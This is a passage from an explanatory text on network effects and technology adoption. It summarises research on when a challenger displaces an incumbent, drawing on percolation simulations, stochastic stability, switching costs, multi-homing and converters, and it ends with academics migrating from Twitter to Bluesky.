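Roca and colleagues simulated 10,000 users on random networks where everyone had the same number of contacts. They assigned A and B to users at random and let everyone reconsider simultaneously until nothing changed. Each data point is an average of 100 runs, each on a new network. Having users reconsider one by one made no important difference. Most users who switched did so only once.

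In the first case, the two options are equally good, both switching costs are 0.25 and everyone has 9 contacts. To stay with their option, users need at least 3 contacts who share it. In a fully mixed population, A and B would coexist at any starting share from 0.25 to 0.75. In the simulations, they coexisted only from about 0.36 to 0.64, and outside that range the more common option took over. Calculating the two prunings separately would have given B a survival point of about 0.38 instead of 0.36.

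Part of this narrowing comes from rounding. A quarter of 9 contacts is 2.25, so a B-user needs 3 contacts on B, or a third, to stay. The rest comes from chance. If B starts with 30% of users, the average B-user has 2.7 contacts on B, but 46% of B-users have two or fewer and switch to A at once. Very few A-users move the other way, so B's share falls to about 16% after one round, and most of the remaining B-users then have too few contacts on B. Both effects are smaller when people have more contacts.

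In the second case, B is again the better challenger, with q = 0.25 and both switching costs at 0.2, and everyone has 6 contacts. An A-user needs 4 contacts on A to stay, while a B-user needs only 1 on B. B would need a starting share above 0.45 to take over in a fully mixed population, but about 0.2 was enough in the simulations.

The first round of switching shows why. These figures follow from placing users at random.

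| B's starting share | A-users who switch to B | B-users who switch to A | B's share after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2% | 53% | 0.06 |
| 0.20 | 10% | 26% | 0.23 |
| 0.30 | 26% | 12% | 0.44 |

When B has 20% of users, the average user of A is far from switching, but one in ten has three or more contacts on B. When these users switch, they bring others closer to switching. B also loses users who have no contacts on B, but it has fewer users to lose than A does.

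B takes over abruptly, going from a minority just below the critical share to nearly universal adoption just above it. At low starting shares B declines gradually, and A comes to dominate when B starts with less than about 10%.

Roca and colleagues conclude that an option survives if it percolates and takes over if it is the only one that percolates. In the second case, however, B can survive without percolating, because two contacts who both use B will keep each other on it for good, even if they don't belong to a large cluster. If B starts with 500 of the 10,000 users, about 130 of those 500 have a contact on B and never leave.

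They also let users choose imperfectly. The chance of switching was

1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)),

where g is the gain from switching, after costs, and T is the amount of noise. A user who would neither gain nor lose switches half the time, and large losses make a switch unlikely. Small and moderate amounts of noise left the pattern intact, and larger amounts favoured B, the better option. The payoffs suggest a reason. An A-user whose contacts all use A loses 0.45 by switching, while a B-user whose contacts all use B loses 0.95. If T is 0.1, the A-user switches by mistake about 1.1% of the time and the B-user about 0.007% of the time.

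### Where the first users are

Real first users are rarely scattered at random, because people recruit their friends, and this makes it easier for B to survive. In the case with 9 contacts, B died out from a starting share of 30% because many B-users had too few contacts on B. If the same people belonged to groups where everyone had at least three contacts on B, none of them would leave.

Clustering can also stop B from growing. On the square grid with a tipping share of 0.45, a solid block of B-users never expands. Yet Lee and Valentinyi (2000), in *Noisy Contagion Without Mutation*, proved that if each person on such a grid starts on the risk-dominant option with some positive probability, that option almost surely takes over a large enough population. Their game has no switching costs, but the result carries over to this example because an A-user still needs two of four contacts on B,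 and B-users are less likely to leave.

A large grid will contain, by chance, a sizeable block of B-users with smaller clusters nearby. An A-user who is next to both the block and one of the clusters has two contacts on B and switches. The next person along the edge then has one contact in the block and one in the new row, so they switch too, and this continues until the whole row has joined. As the block grows, its edges get longer and are more likely to meet another cluster, so the block becomes more likely to keep growing.

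A few scattered users or a compact group can start such a process on a random network only if the tipping share is very low. Lelarge (2010), in *Diffusion and Cascading Behavior in Random Networks*, found that if everyone has z contacts, the contagion threshold of a random network is 1/z. This is the lowest threshold possible for a connected network with z contacts per person. People's contacts rarely know each other, so someone newly exposed to B usually has only one contact who uses it. With 6 contacts, the threshold is 0.17, well below the tipping share of 0.45. B's takeover in the simulations therefore depended on starting with about a fifth of the population.

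Lelarge applies this to a firm that advertises to people at random. If the firm reaches too few, each new user sets off only a small cascade. Above a critical share, the cascades join up and B spreads to most of the network. Advertising to more people then adds little, because most of them would have switched anyway.

### Friends who know each other

The simulated networks also contain very few triangles, sets of three people who all know each other. In real networks, two friends of the same person often know each other, which researchers call clustering. In *How Clustering Affects Epidemics in Random Networks*, Coupechoux and Lelarge (2012) added triangles by replacing some people with groups whose members all know each other. A person with four contacts, for example, becomes a group of four people with one outside contact each, like Morris's families. This let Coupechoux and Lelarge vary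 clustering while holding the distribution of contacts fixed.

Clustering made simple contagion harder, since links within a group lead back to people already reached. It also made threshold contagion harder when people had few contacts. When people had many contacts, clustering made it easier for a single user to start a large cascade, but the cascade reached fewer people.

*Diffusion of complex contagions* puts the choice in terms of reach and reinforcement.

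Random links carry B to new people, while links among friends give the same person several contacts who use B. According to *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (2024), clustered networks outperform random ones by five percent or more only if reinforcement from several contacts at least doubles the basic chance of adoption. Empirical studies of social influence rarely find an effect that strong. Such an effect may be more common for products that are useless to a lone user, since the basic chance of adopting them is close to zero.

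### People with many contacts

The simulations gave everyone the same number of contacts. In reality some people have far more contacts than others, and these people are harder to convert at a given tipping share. If the tipping share is 0.45, someone with two contacts needs one of them on B before switching, and someone with fifty needs 23.

Lelarge studied random networks in which the number of contacts varies. A single user can start a large cascade only if there is a large connected set of people whom one contact can convert. At a tipping share of 0.15, these are the people with six contacts or fewer. If links form completely at random, this condition holds when the average number of contacts is between just over 1 and about 7.5. Below that range, the network is too sparse for B to spread far. Above it, too many people have so many contacts on A that one contact on B cannot convert them.

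Near the upper end of the range, most new users start no cascade, but a rare one starts a cascade that reaches almost everyone. Many small challengers could therefore fail in a market before one that is no better than the others takes it over. In such networks, a single user cannot start a large cascade if the tipping share is above 0.25.

*Random utility coordination games on networks* (Pęski, 2025) extends risk dominance to populations in which people have different tipping shares. When everyone has the same tipping share, the criterion favours B if that share is below one half, as in Morris's result. Suppose instead that 30% of people would use B whatever others did, and the other 70% would switch only if more than 60% of their contacts used it. In a fully mixed population, B could stay at 30%. Pęski's criterion selects everyone using B, because the average tipping share is 0.42 and no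 partial level of adoption scores higher than full adoption. On some networks, including certain grids, every equilibrium is close to the outcome the criterion selects.

### Firms that choose whom to recruit

A firm that knows the network can choose its first users instead of advertising at random. Goyal and Kearns (2012), in *Competitive Contagion in Networks*, study two firms that do this at the same time. Each can recruit a limited number of people. Everyone else starts with neither product and keeps the first one they adopt, so the model describes two newcomers competing for new users rather than a challenger taking users from an incumbent.

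Adoption has two steps. The share of a person's contacts who have either product determines the chance that the person adopts one. The split between the two products among those contacts then determines which one the person chooses.

One of Goyal and Kearns's examples has two separate communities, one of 10 people and one of 100. In each community, two influential members are connected to all the ordinary members. Each firm can recruit one person. If a person's chance of adopting equals the share of their contacts who have adopted, each firm recruits an influential member of the large community, and all 100 people adopt.

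Now suppose that a person has only a 2% chance of adopting when half of their contacts use one product or the other. Both firms may then end up in the small community, with 5 users each. A firm that moved alone to the large community would expect about 3 users, its recruit plus 2% of the 98 ordinary members. Both firms would gain by moving together, so they face the same coordination problem as their users.

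Goyal and Kearns show that such waste is limited if each additional adopting contact raises the chance of adoption by no more than the one before, and if people choose between the products in proportion to their contacts' choices. In any equilibrium, the firms then get at least a quarter as many users in total as they would with the best placement. Chen and Wu report that later work raised this bound to a half, for any number of firms. Under the same conditions, and if firms don't randomise, the ratio of the larger firm's users to the smaller firm's is at most twice the ratio of their budgets.

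Neither guarantee is likely to hold for products with strong network effects. Goyal and Kearns suggest that few people join a social networking service until a good share of their friends have joined one, and that they then strongly favour the service most of those friends use. If a person's chance of adopting rises even slightly faster than in proportion to the share of their contacts who have adopted, then on some networks the waste has no upper limit. A slight bias towards the product more common among a person's contacts likewise removes any limit on the larger firm's advantage.

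Suppose three influential people are connected to everyone else, and one firm recruits two of them while its rival recruits the third. If people choose in proportion to their contacts' choices, the first firm gets twice as many users as its rival. If the odds of choosing a product instead rise with the cube of the ratio of its users to its rival's among a person's contacts, the first firm gets eight times as many.

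## The long run when users sometimes make mistakes

The users in the last section chose the option with the highest payoff given their contacts' current choices, so a population that had settled on A stayed there. Real people sometimes choose an option that doesn't suit them because they misjudge what their colleagues use, are curious, or are new and don't know what is usual. If such mistakes can happen in any period, no outcome is permanent, because enough of them at once can move the whole population from A to B or back. But one option may be much harder to displace than the other, and the population will then use that option most of the time.

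### Counting mistakes

Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a finite population in which the option with the higher payoff gains users, but each user has a small chance of choosing at random in every period. Norman (2003), in *The Evolution of Coordination under Inertia*, gives an example that fits this model, in which people choose between Apple's Macintosh (A) and the IBM standard (B). A makes everyone more productive if all use it, but B has wider outside support, so its users lose less when a colleague uses the other type.

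| | Other person uses A | Other person uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 6 | 2 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 5 |

A is payoff-dominant because everyone gets 6 if all use A, compared with 5 if all use B. B is risk-dominant because a user facing someone equally likely to use either gets 4.5 on average from B, compared with 4 from A. If a share x_B of the others use B, the payoff from B minus the payoff from A is 5x_B − 2, which is zero at the tipping share of 0.4. This is the base model's comparison at q = 0.4, with every amount five times as large.

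Suppose nine people all use A, and each has a 1% chance of making a mistake in any period. The rest gain by switching to B only if four people choose it by mistake in the same period, which happens about once in 800,000 periods. Once all nine use B, six must choose A by mistake in the same period to undo the change, which happens about once in 12 billion periods. In the long run, the group therefore spends about 15,000 times as long on B as on A. If mistakes are ten times rarer, both switches take longer to occur, and the ratio rises to about 1.5 million.

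A long-run equilibrium, also called a stochastically stable state, is one in which the population still spends a positive share of its time as mistakes become vanishingly rare. With n users, leaving A takes about q·n simultaneous mistakes and leaving B takes about (1 − q)·n. B is therefore the only long-run equilibrium if q is below one half, which is also when B is risk-dominant. Mailath and colleagues showed that the risk-dominant option prevails even when the other one is payoff-dominant, as A is here. According to Norman, Peyton Young reached the same conclusion in 1993 with a different model, in which people respond to a sample of others' past choices.

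Users' mistakes eventually undo any lead, so the starting point has no effect on the long run. In Arthur's model, by contrast, a few early arrivals could decide the winner permanently.

However, the outcome depends on how people adjust. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) surveys several models in which the safer option loses its advantage. The payoff-dominant option can prevail if people copy whoever is doing best instead of working out the best reply to the current shares. It can also prevail if people are free to move, because they leave places where others use the safer option for places where others use the payoff-dominant one. If some people can't move, they may stay behind on the safer option, and both options survive.

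### Resting places between A and B

Norman (2007), in *Rapid Evolution under Inertia*, adds a switching cost to this kind of model. Suppose 100 people face the payoffs in the table, and changing computer costs 1 in either direction. An A-user switches only if the gain, 5x_B − 2, is above 1, which requires more than 60 B-users. A B-user switches only if the gain, 2 − 5x_B, is above 1, which requires fewer than 20 B-users. With 20 to 60 B-users, nobody switches. This is the no-switch range of the base model, and it adds 41 rest points between "all use A" and "all use B".

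If switching is free, 40 people must choose B by mistake in the same period for the others to be willing to follow. If only 30 do, they all go back to A in the next period. With the switching cost, B needs more than 60 users before others follow, but only the first 20 mistakes have to coincide. Those 20 people then stay on B, because going back would gain them no more than the switching cost. The remaining mistakes can happen one at a time, with long gaps between them.

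| | Switching is free | Switching costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that must coincide to reach B | about 40 | about 20 |
| Mistakes that must coincide to leave B | about 60 | about 40 |

The switching cost therefore makes B displace A sooner. If each person has a 10% chance of choosing the wrong option in any period, at least 20 of them make mistakes in the same period about once every 500 periods, while at least 40 do so less than once every 300 trillion. The population also crosses the no-switch range quickly. With 20 B-users and 80 A-users, four times as many people can switch to B by mistake as can switch to A, so B's share tends to rise towards one half.

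Norman borrows an analogy for this from the economist Glenn Ellison. A mouse would hardly ever evolve into a bat if it had to acquire the ten mutations for a wing all at once, but the mutations could accumulate one by one if each produced an animal that could survive.

In the base model, the cost of leaving A protected the incumbent and the cost of leaving B protected a challenger with few users. Here the second effect speeds up displacement. Displacement leaves users worse off in this example, since they give up A, which is worth 6 to each of them, for B, which is worth 5. The population leaves B more often than it would if switching were free, but it still spends nearly all its time on B when mistakes are rare enough.

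Even the shorter wait can be extremely long. If the chance of a mistake is 1% instead of 10%, 20 of 100 people make a mistake in the same period about once in 4 × 10¹⁹ periods. At one period per second, that is nearly a hundred times the age of the universe. The wait is even longer in a population of 1,000, where 200 people have to make a mistake in the same period.

### When the prediction breaks down

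A switching cost that is the same in both directions lowers both numbers of mistakes equally, so B remains the long-run equilibrium. But if the cost exceeds 3, the most anyone can gain by leaving A, nobody switches on purpose, and the population can get from any state to any other one mistake at a time. Every state is then a long-run equilibrium, so the model no longer rules out any outcome.

The prediction is doubtful even at somewhat lower switching costs. If switching costs 2.5, B-users never switch on purpose, and A-users do so only once B has more than 90 of the 100 users. The population can move from A to B one mistake at a time, whereas leaving B takes ten mistakes at once, so the number of mistakes required still favours B. But mistakes also push the population towards an even split, because the option with more users loses more of them by mistake.

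At a mistake rate of 1%, ten people leave B in the same period about once in 13 million periods. Returning from an even split to more than 90 B-users takes about 10¹⁸ periods, so the population spends nearly all its time split between A and B. By this rough calculation, the population spends most of its time on B only if mistakes are rarer than about one in 2,000.

Unequal costs can reverse the prediction. In the terms of the base model, the mistakes that must coincide are a share q − c_B of the population to reach B and 1 − q − c_A to leave it. As long as both shares are above zero, B is the long-run equilibrium if

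q + (c_A − c_B)/2 < 0.5.

The left side is the middle of the no-switch range. With q = 0.25, leaving A would have to cost 0.5 more than leaving B for A to prevail. In the computer example, where B's lead is smaller, a cost of 1.5 for leaving A and none for leaving B is enough. It then takes 40 simultaneous mistakes to move users from A to B, but only 30 to move them back.

Norman suggests that a new technology might be costly to adopt but free to abandon, which could lock users into an inferior standard. Norman also doubts that such a cost would recur. Someone who has learned B, gone back to A and then returns to B shouldn't have to learn it again.

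### Neighbours on a ring

In a large population, it makes little sense to wait for a large share of people to make the same mistake at once. Ellison (1993) concluded in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that history largely determines the outcome in large populations where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Mistakes can matter much more when people deal only with a few neighbours, as in Ellison's model, where people stand in a circle and interact with those closest to them on either side.

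Suppose each person on the ring has two neighbours, the tipping share is 0.4 and switching is free. One neighbour on B is enough to make B the better choice. If everyone uses A and two adjacent people choose B by mistake, B spreads from them around the whole ring, as it did along the line in Morris's model. If everyone uses B and two adjacent people choose A by mistake, each still has one neighbour on B and switches back.

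On a ring of 1,000 people with a 1% chance of mistakes, two neighbours choose B by mistake in the same period about once every ten periods. If everyone met everyone, B would need 400 mistakes in a single period, but the average is ten. Weidenholzer points out that the speed on a ring doesn't depend on the size of the population. A ring ten times as long has ten times as many places where B can start.

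### A prediction that comes and goes

In *Local Interactions under Switching Costs*, Jiang and Weidenholzer (2016) add a switching cost to the ring that is the same in both directions. In one of their examples, relabelled here, the challenger B is both better and safer than A. B gives a payoff of 1.1 against another B-user and 0.1 against an A-user, while A gives 1 against another A-user and 0 against a B-user. Users compare average payoffs across all their neighbours, so when a share x_B of those neighbours use B, its average payoff is 2x_B − 0.9 higher than A's.

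With two neighbours, the difference between the payoffs from B and A can take only three values. B's payoff is 0.9 lower than A's if neither neighbour uses B, 0.1 higher if one does and 1.1 higher if both do. The long-run prediction changes when the switching cost passes one of these amounts.

| Switching cost | Mistakes that must coincide to leave A | Mistakes that must coincide to leave B | Long-run equilibria |
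|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | 2 | many | All use B |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 2 | 2 | All use A, all use B |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 1 | 2 | All use B |
| Above 1.1 | 1 | 1 | Every resting state |

At a switching cost of up to 0.1, B spreads from any two neighbours who use it. Above 0.1, an A-user with one neighbour on each option gains too little to switch, so blocks of A-users and B-users can exist side by side. A single mistake at the border between two blocks moves the border by one person, and a series of such mistakes can lead everyone to use A or everyone to use B. The long-run outcome therefore depends on how many mistakes it takes to start a block. A lone user of either option switches back when surrounded by users of the other, so starting a block of either takes two mistakes. Both options are therefore long-run equilibria.

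When the switching cost is between 0.9 and 1.1, a lone B-user no longer goes back to A, but a lone A-user still switches to B because the gain of 1.1 exceeds the cost. Starting a block of B-users now takes one mistake, while starting a block of A-users takes two, so B is again the only long-run equilibrium. Above 1.1, a lone A-user stays too, and users switch only by mistake.

The prediction alternates because neighbours can only be counted in whole numbers. If each user has six neighbours, three on each side, the same payoffs give the following results.

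| Switching cost | Neighbours on B that keep a B-user there | Neighbours on A that keep an A-user there | Long-run equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | more than 1.8, so 2 | more than 2.4, so 3 | All use B |
| 0.5 | more than 1.2, so 2 | more than 1.8, so 2 | All use A, all use B |
| 0.6 | more than 0.9, so 1 | more than 1.5, so 2 | All use B |

Before rounding, an A-user needs 0.6 more neighbours on the same option than a B-user. Rounding up to whole people makes this difference either one person or zero. The unrounded difference grows with the number of neighbours. With ten neighbours, it is exactly one person, so the two numbers can never round to the same value, and B is the only long-run equilibrium until the cost exceeds 1.1. This is why the alternation doesn't appear in Norman's large, fully mixed populations.

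It also requires a close contest. With two neighbours and q = 0.25, as in the earlier example of a better challenger, the difference is already one person. B is then the only long-run equilibrium unless the switching cost is above 0.75, in which case nobody switches on purpose.

Jiang and Weidenholzer suggest that their result may help explain why inferior standards survive, since A remains a long-run equilibrium in some cases even though B is both better and safer. They also suggest that the ring may be a less reliable model than it seemed, because its prediction changes back and forth as the switching cost rises. The second reading seems more convincing. They acknowledge that the rounding problem comes from assuming that every mistake is equally likely, and it is hard to imagine a market where raising the switching cost from 0.3 to 0.5 makes A viable and raising it to 0.6 makes A unviable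 again.

The result also holds only if mistakes are extremely rare. At costs between 0.1 and 0.9, the population spends nearly all its time on a single option only if a block of users usually disappears or takes over before another block starts. On a ring of 1,000 people with two neighbours each, a rough calculation suggests that this requires a mistake rate of about one in a million or less. If mistakes are more common, patches of A and B coexist most of the time.

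### How long is the long run?

Whether switching costs speed up displacement depends on who meets whom. In a fully mixed population, they let B keep the users it has gained by mistake. On the ring, B can spread without switching costs once two neighbours use it. With the payoffs in Jiang and Weidenholzer's example, a cost of 0.2 stops this spread. The borders of the block of B-users then move only when someone makes a mistake, as often backwards as forwards. On a ring of 1,000 people, B then has only about one chance in 1,000 of eventually spreading from two neighbours to everyone, whereas without the cost it would be almost certain to do so.

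The shape of the network also matters when people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Andrea Montanari and Amin Saberi showed in 2010 that a better option then spreads quickly through networks where people are mainly linked to those nearby, and much more slowly through networks with many long-range links. A long-range link can carry B to a new place, but someone who adopts it there is surrounded by A-users and is likely to switch back to A.

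In 2014, Gabriel Kreindler and Peyton Young showed that if B is sufficiently better and people make enough mistakes, the expected time for B to spread has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the network's size or structure. In 2020, Itai Arieli and colleagues extended this result to networks in which people have different numbers of contacts, and to several innovations competing at once.

Frequent mistakes can shorten the wait in a large, fully mixed population. Suppose q is 0.25, switching is free, and users follow the noise formula from the percolation model, where T is the amount of noise. If T is 0.1, 7.6% of users choose B by mistake when everyone is on A. This makes B more attractive, so 15% choose it in the next period, then 27%, 54% and 95%. B takes over in a few periods without any unusual coincidence. If T is 0.05, only 0.7% choose B at first, and its share stays below 1% until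 a very large number of users happen to make mistakes at the same time.

A switching cost can have the same effect as lower noise. If T is 0.1 but switching in either direction costs 0.2, far fewer A-users switch by mistake at first, and B's share stops growing at about 2.4%. In Norman's example, a switching cost shortened the wait, but there it did not affect how often people made mistakes.

### Mistakes that depend on the cost

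Some mistakes may be unrelated to the cost of switching. A new employee who doesn't know what colleagues use may choose the wrong program however hard it is to change later. But existing users will try an alternative out of curiosity less often if it means buying new equipment or losing files.

The long-run prediction can change if people on different options make mistakes at different rates. Norman reports that James Bergin and Barton Lipman proved in 1996 that suitable mistake rates can make any strict equilibrium the long-run outcome. In a strict equilibrium, each player would lose by deviating alone. In the computer example with free switching, suppose B-users make mistakes with a probability of 1% and A-users with a probability of 0.01%, the square of 1%. One mistake by an A-user is then as unlikely as two by B-users. Moving from A to B takes 40 mistakes by A-users, which are as unlikely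 as 80 by B-users, while moving from B to A takes only 60 mistakes by B-users. A therefore becomes the long-run equilibrium if the A-users' rate remains the square of the B-users' rate as both fall.

Norman's answer draws on work by Lawrence Blume, who found that the risk-dominant option prevails under any pattern of mistakes that depends only on payoff differences and not on which option people use. This condition allows a rule that makes everyone more careful when they have more to lose, but excludes one that makes A-users more careful than B-users simply because they use A.

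The effect on speed is less certain. Norman shows that switching costs still shorten the wait if they don't reduce the chance of a mistake too sharply. In the computer example, the switching cost of 1 halves the number of mistakes that must coincide to reach B, from 40 to 20. When mistakes are rare, the wait is therefore still shorter as long as the mistake rate with the cost is higher than the square of the rate without it. If people make mistakes 1% of the time when switching is free, the rate with the cost could fall to almost one in 10,000 and the wait would still be shorter.

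Norman's earlier paper replaces the fixed mistake rate with switching costs that vary across people and periods. The average cost is positive, but someone occasionally draws a negative one, perhaps because they enjoy novelty or dislike conforming. These people may switch even though it lowers their payoff. A higher average cost makes every switch less likely, but it also creates more states in which the population can settle. B remains the long-run equilibrium for many common cost distributions, including the normal distribution, as long as the average cost is not too high. Switching costs shorten the wait to reach the long-run equilibrium only if they are small on average, the population is large and everyone reconsiders at the same time.

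If people reconsider one at a time, switching costs lengthen the wait for B to displace A. The population has to pass through every number of B-users on its way from A to B, whether or not switching costs let it rest there. The resting places no longer replace an unlikely jump with a series of smaller steps, so the cost only makes each step less likely. Reconsidering one at a time seems closer to how people change computers or messaging apps, since they rarely all decide in the same week. The result counts against a general claim that switching costs speed up displacement.

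*Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games* (Staudigl, 2012) sets out three common assumptions about mistakes. The chance of a mistake may be the same whatever the loss, fall exponentially with the loss (logit), or fall exponentially with the square of the loss (probit). Applying these assumptions to the 100 people in the computer example, with no switching costs and one decision at a time, gives the following measures of how hard it is to leave each option.

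| Chance of a mistake | Difficulty of leaving A | Difficulty of leaving B |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every loss | 40 | 60 |
| Falls exponentially with the loss (logit) | 40 | 90 |
| Falls exponentially with the square of the loss (probit) | 27 | 90 |

The numbers are comparable only within a row, and a higher number means a longer wait. B is harder to leave in every row, so it is the long-run equilibrium under all three assumptions. B's advantage over A is larger when mistakes depend on losses, because a user who is the only one to leave B loses 3, compared with 2 for leaving A. B-users are therefore less likely to make the first mistakes that would start a move away from it.

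Staudigl extends the analysis to two separate populations that play against each other and can have different payoffs. Staudigl also concludes from earlier work that these methods can't provide a robust theory of which equilibrium people will reach.

Jiang and Weidenholzer cite an experiment by Michael Mäs and Heinrich Nax in which people made fewer mistakes when they stood to lose more, as the logit rule predicts. But when the losses were small, a constant rate may have described their behaviour better. People could therefore make mistakes at a steady rate near the tipping share, where the wrong choice loses them little, and still almost never be the first to leave an option everyone else uses.

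## Using both options, and other ways to leave the old one

So far, we have assumed that each user has either A or B. Using both, called multi-homing, helps the challenger by making B easier to try. But it also helps the incumbent, because people who use both can still be reached on A, so their friends have less reason to switch.

### A third choice

*The role of compatibility in the diffusion of technologies through social networks* (Immorlica, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2007) studies a network in which each person can use A, B or, at an extra cost, both. A and B represent products such as operating systems, instant messengers and document formats.

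The base model needs only small changes to let people use both options. Two people can deal with each other through any option they share, and if both have A and B, they use the better one. Let c_AB be the cost per period of using both options instead of one, with no switching costs for now. Suppose q is 0.4, so B is 1.5 times as good as A. People stand in a line with one neighbour on each side, and two adjacent people start on B. If nobody could use both, B would spread along the whole line.

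The person next to the B-users has one neighbour on each option. This person gets 0.2 from A alone, 0.3 from B alone, and 0.5 − c_AB from using both. If this person uses both, the next person along has one neighbour using both and one using only A. That next person gets 0.3 from B alone, 0.5 − c_AB from using both, and 0.4 from A alone, because both neighbours still use A.

| Cost of using both | Payoff from using both | What happens |
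|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | Use of both spreads along the line, and people behind the front drop A |
| 0.15 | 0.35 | One person on each side uses both, and B spreads no further |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | People switch straight from A to B, which spreads along the line |

In the middle row, the people who use both options form a buffer. They keep both because this lets them deal with all their neighbours. The A-users behind them can reach all their own neighbours on A, so they have no reason to change. A survives even though everyone would get 0.6 if all used B, compared with 0.4 if all used A.

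On this line, B gets stuck when c_AB is between 0.5 − q and q/2. That range exists only if q is above one third, which means B is less than twice as good as A. With q at 0.25, as in the earlier examples, no buffer can stop B. Immorlica and colleagues found more generally that, in some cases, a technology survives the arrival of another only if the cost of using both is within a narrow, intermediate range. The owner of an incumbent that is slightly worse than its challenger might therefore prefer partial compatibility to full compatibility or none, for example by letting its program open the rival's files but not edit them properly.

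Two incumbents can also use limited compatibility against a newcomer. Suppose someone has six contacts, of whom two use incumbent A1, two use incumbent A2 and two use the newcomer, B. The intrinsic benefit is 0.4 for each incumbent and 0.6 for B. B alone gives this person 0.2, and either incumbent alone gives 0.13. If the incumbents cut the cost of using A1 and A2 together to 0.05, using both gives 0.22 after that cost. The person then has no reason to move to B, as long as using B alongside an older product costs much more. Immorlica and colleagues call this a limited "strategic alliance".

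*Diffusion of innovations in finite networks* (2019) reports that letting people use both options can protect the status quo in finite networks too, if the cost of using both is low enough that people do it. B spread most easily on regular lattices and least easily on random networks where everyone had the same number of contacts.

### When the incumbent is the safer choice

In the line example, B was both better and safer than A. Goyal and Janssen (1997), in *Non-Exclusive Conventions and Social Coordination*, studied the case where one option is better and the other is safer. They imagine 100 researchers in a line, each of whom deals with the two nearest people on either side. Ten subscribe to electronic network B and the other 90 to network A. The payoffs, relabelled here, are as follows.

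| | Other person uses A | Other person uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 8 | 7 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 10 |

B is payoff-dominant and A is risk-dominant. A researcher with both subscriptions gets 10 from a contact who has B and 8 from one who has only A, minus the cost of the second subscription.

A researcher at the border has two contacts on each network. B alone gives 7 on average, A alone gives 7.5, and both give 9 minus the cost of the second subscription. Border researchers therefore take both if the second costs less than 1.5. The next A-user then has two contacts with both subscriptions and two with only A, and gets 8 from A alone or 9 minus the extra cost from both. If that cost is below 1, this person also takes both, and the double subscription spreads.

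If the extra cost of using both is between 1 and 1.25, B spreads more slowly. The border researcher on the B side goes back to B alone, because that now gives 8.5, while using both gives 9.5 minus the extra cost. The next A-user then has one contact on B, one on both and two on A. Staying with A gives this person 7.75 and using both gives 9 minus the extra cost, so they now choose both. Above 1.25, B stops spreading. The table shows the outcomes when researchers reconsider one at a time.

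| Extra cost of the second subscription | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 1.25 | B takes over, just behind the advancing double subscription |
| Between 1.25 and 1.5 | A and B coexist, with a researcher who uses both in between |
| Above 1.5 | A takes over |

The middle row matches the buffer in the first example. Goyal and Janssen illustrate coexistence with a cost of exactly 1, but at that cost it depends on a border researcher keeping both subscriptions when B alone would give the same payoff. In the bottom row, using both is too expensive, so the border moves in favour of the safer option, here A. Goyal and Janssen compare the second subscription to insurance against meeting someone on the other network. If the insurance is cheap, people at the border don't have to worry about which option is safer.

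If all 100 researchers were equally likely to deal with each other, the starting numbers would matter much more. With 10 people starting on B, taking both subscriptions gives 8.2 minus the cost of the second, while A alone gives 7.9. Everyone would therefore take both, and later drop A, only if the second subscription cost less than 0.3. With 90 people starting on B, B would win whatever the cost. On the line, reversing the starting numbers wouldn't change the outcome, since people at the border see the same four contacts either way.

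The outcome in the middle case depends on the network. Oyama and Takahashi (2010), in *Contagion and Uninvadability in Social Networks with Bilingual Option*, worked out what can happen across all possible networks. With Goyal and Janssen's payoffs, their formulas show that B can spread from a small group to everyone in at least one network if the cost is below 1.33. At a cost of 1.3, B cannot spread along the line of researchers but could take over a population with a different pattern of contacts. In another of their examples, either option can spread from a small group when the cost is between 1.67 and 2.11, but the two spread in different kinds of network.

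Using both options can also be a temporary stage for a whole population. In a similar game, *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026) finds that when many people already use a compatible option, its use tends to grow before people switch to the better technology.

### Converters

A converter, or gateway, such as a program that translates between two document formats, lets users of different options interact without adopting both. Sen, Jin and colleagues (2010) note in *Modeling the dynamics of network technology adoption and the role of converters* that converters can help a newcomer overcome an incumbent's installed base but cost money to develop and deploy.

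Converters also tend to lose something in translation. Suppose a free converter works in both directions and carries a share f of an option's intrinsic benefit. In a fully mixed population, the tipping share changes from q + c_A to

(q + c_A − f(1 − q)) / (1 − f).

With q = 0.25 and c_A = 0.2, a converter that carries half the benefit lowers the tipping share from 0.45 to 0.15. A converter that carries 60% lowers it to zero, so even the first person has no reason to stay on A. With a perfect converter, other people's choices no longer affect the decision, and users switch if B's advantage, 1 − 2q, is greater than the switching cost.

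A converter that works in both directions also makes it easier to stay on A, because A-users can still reach people who have left. If leaving A costs 0.4, a two-way converter that carries half the benefit lowers the tipping share from 0.65 to 0.55, while one that worked only for B-users would lower it to 0.44. If leaving A costs 0.6, and a joint move would therefore be a mistake, the two-way converter raises the tipping share from 0.85 to 0.95.

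### Joining without leaving

Switching costs make using both A and B more attractive, because someone who adds B keeps everything they have on A. Suppose q is 0.25, using both costs 0.1, and closing an A account costs 0.4, the value of the messages and followers the user would lose. If people could use only one, an A-user would move to B only if more than 65% of their contacts were there.

Now suppose that some contacts have added B and kept A. The user can already reach them on A, so the gain from adding B is the difference in quality, 0.5, multiplied by the share of contacts who have added it. This gain exceeds the 0.1 cost of using both once that share is above 20%. If using both cost only 0.005, the threshold would be 1%, and a single contact who had added B would be enough to persuade someone with 50 contacts.

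Once everyone has both accounts, closing A would save 0.1 and cost 0.4, so nobody closes it. In this model, even after everyone has adopted B, it displaces A only if closing A costs less than keeping it.

### From Twitter/X to Bluesky

The same pattern appeared in 2023 and 2024, when Twitter (now X) lost some of its users' attention to Bluesky, a newer social media platform. In *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, Dorian Quelle and colleagues followed 276,431 academics who had Twitter accounts and looked for them among 16.7 million Bluesky accounts.

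The researchers used names, usernames and profile descriptions to shortlist up to 30 Bluesky accounts for each academic. They then used a language model, trained on hand-checked pairs, to identify which account, if any, belonged to the same person. Comparing usernames alone would have missed almost half of the matches they found, because only 53% of the matched academics had the same username on both services. In tests, the shortlists contained about 87% of the true matches, and the model correctly identified 93% of those, which suggests that the method missed about a fifth of the accounts.

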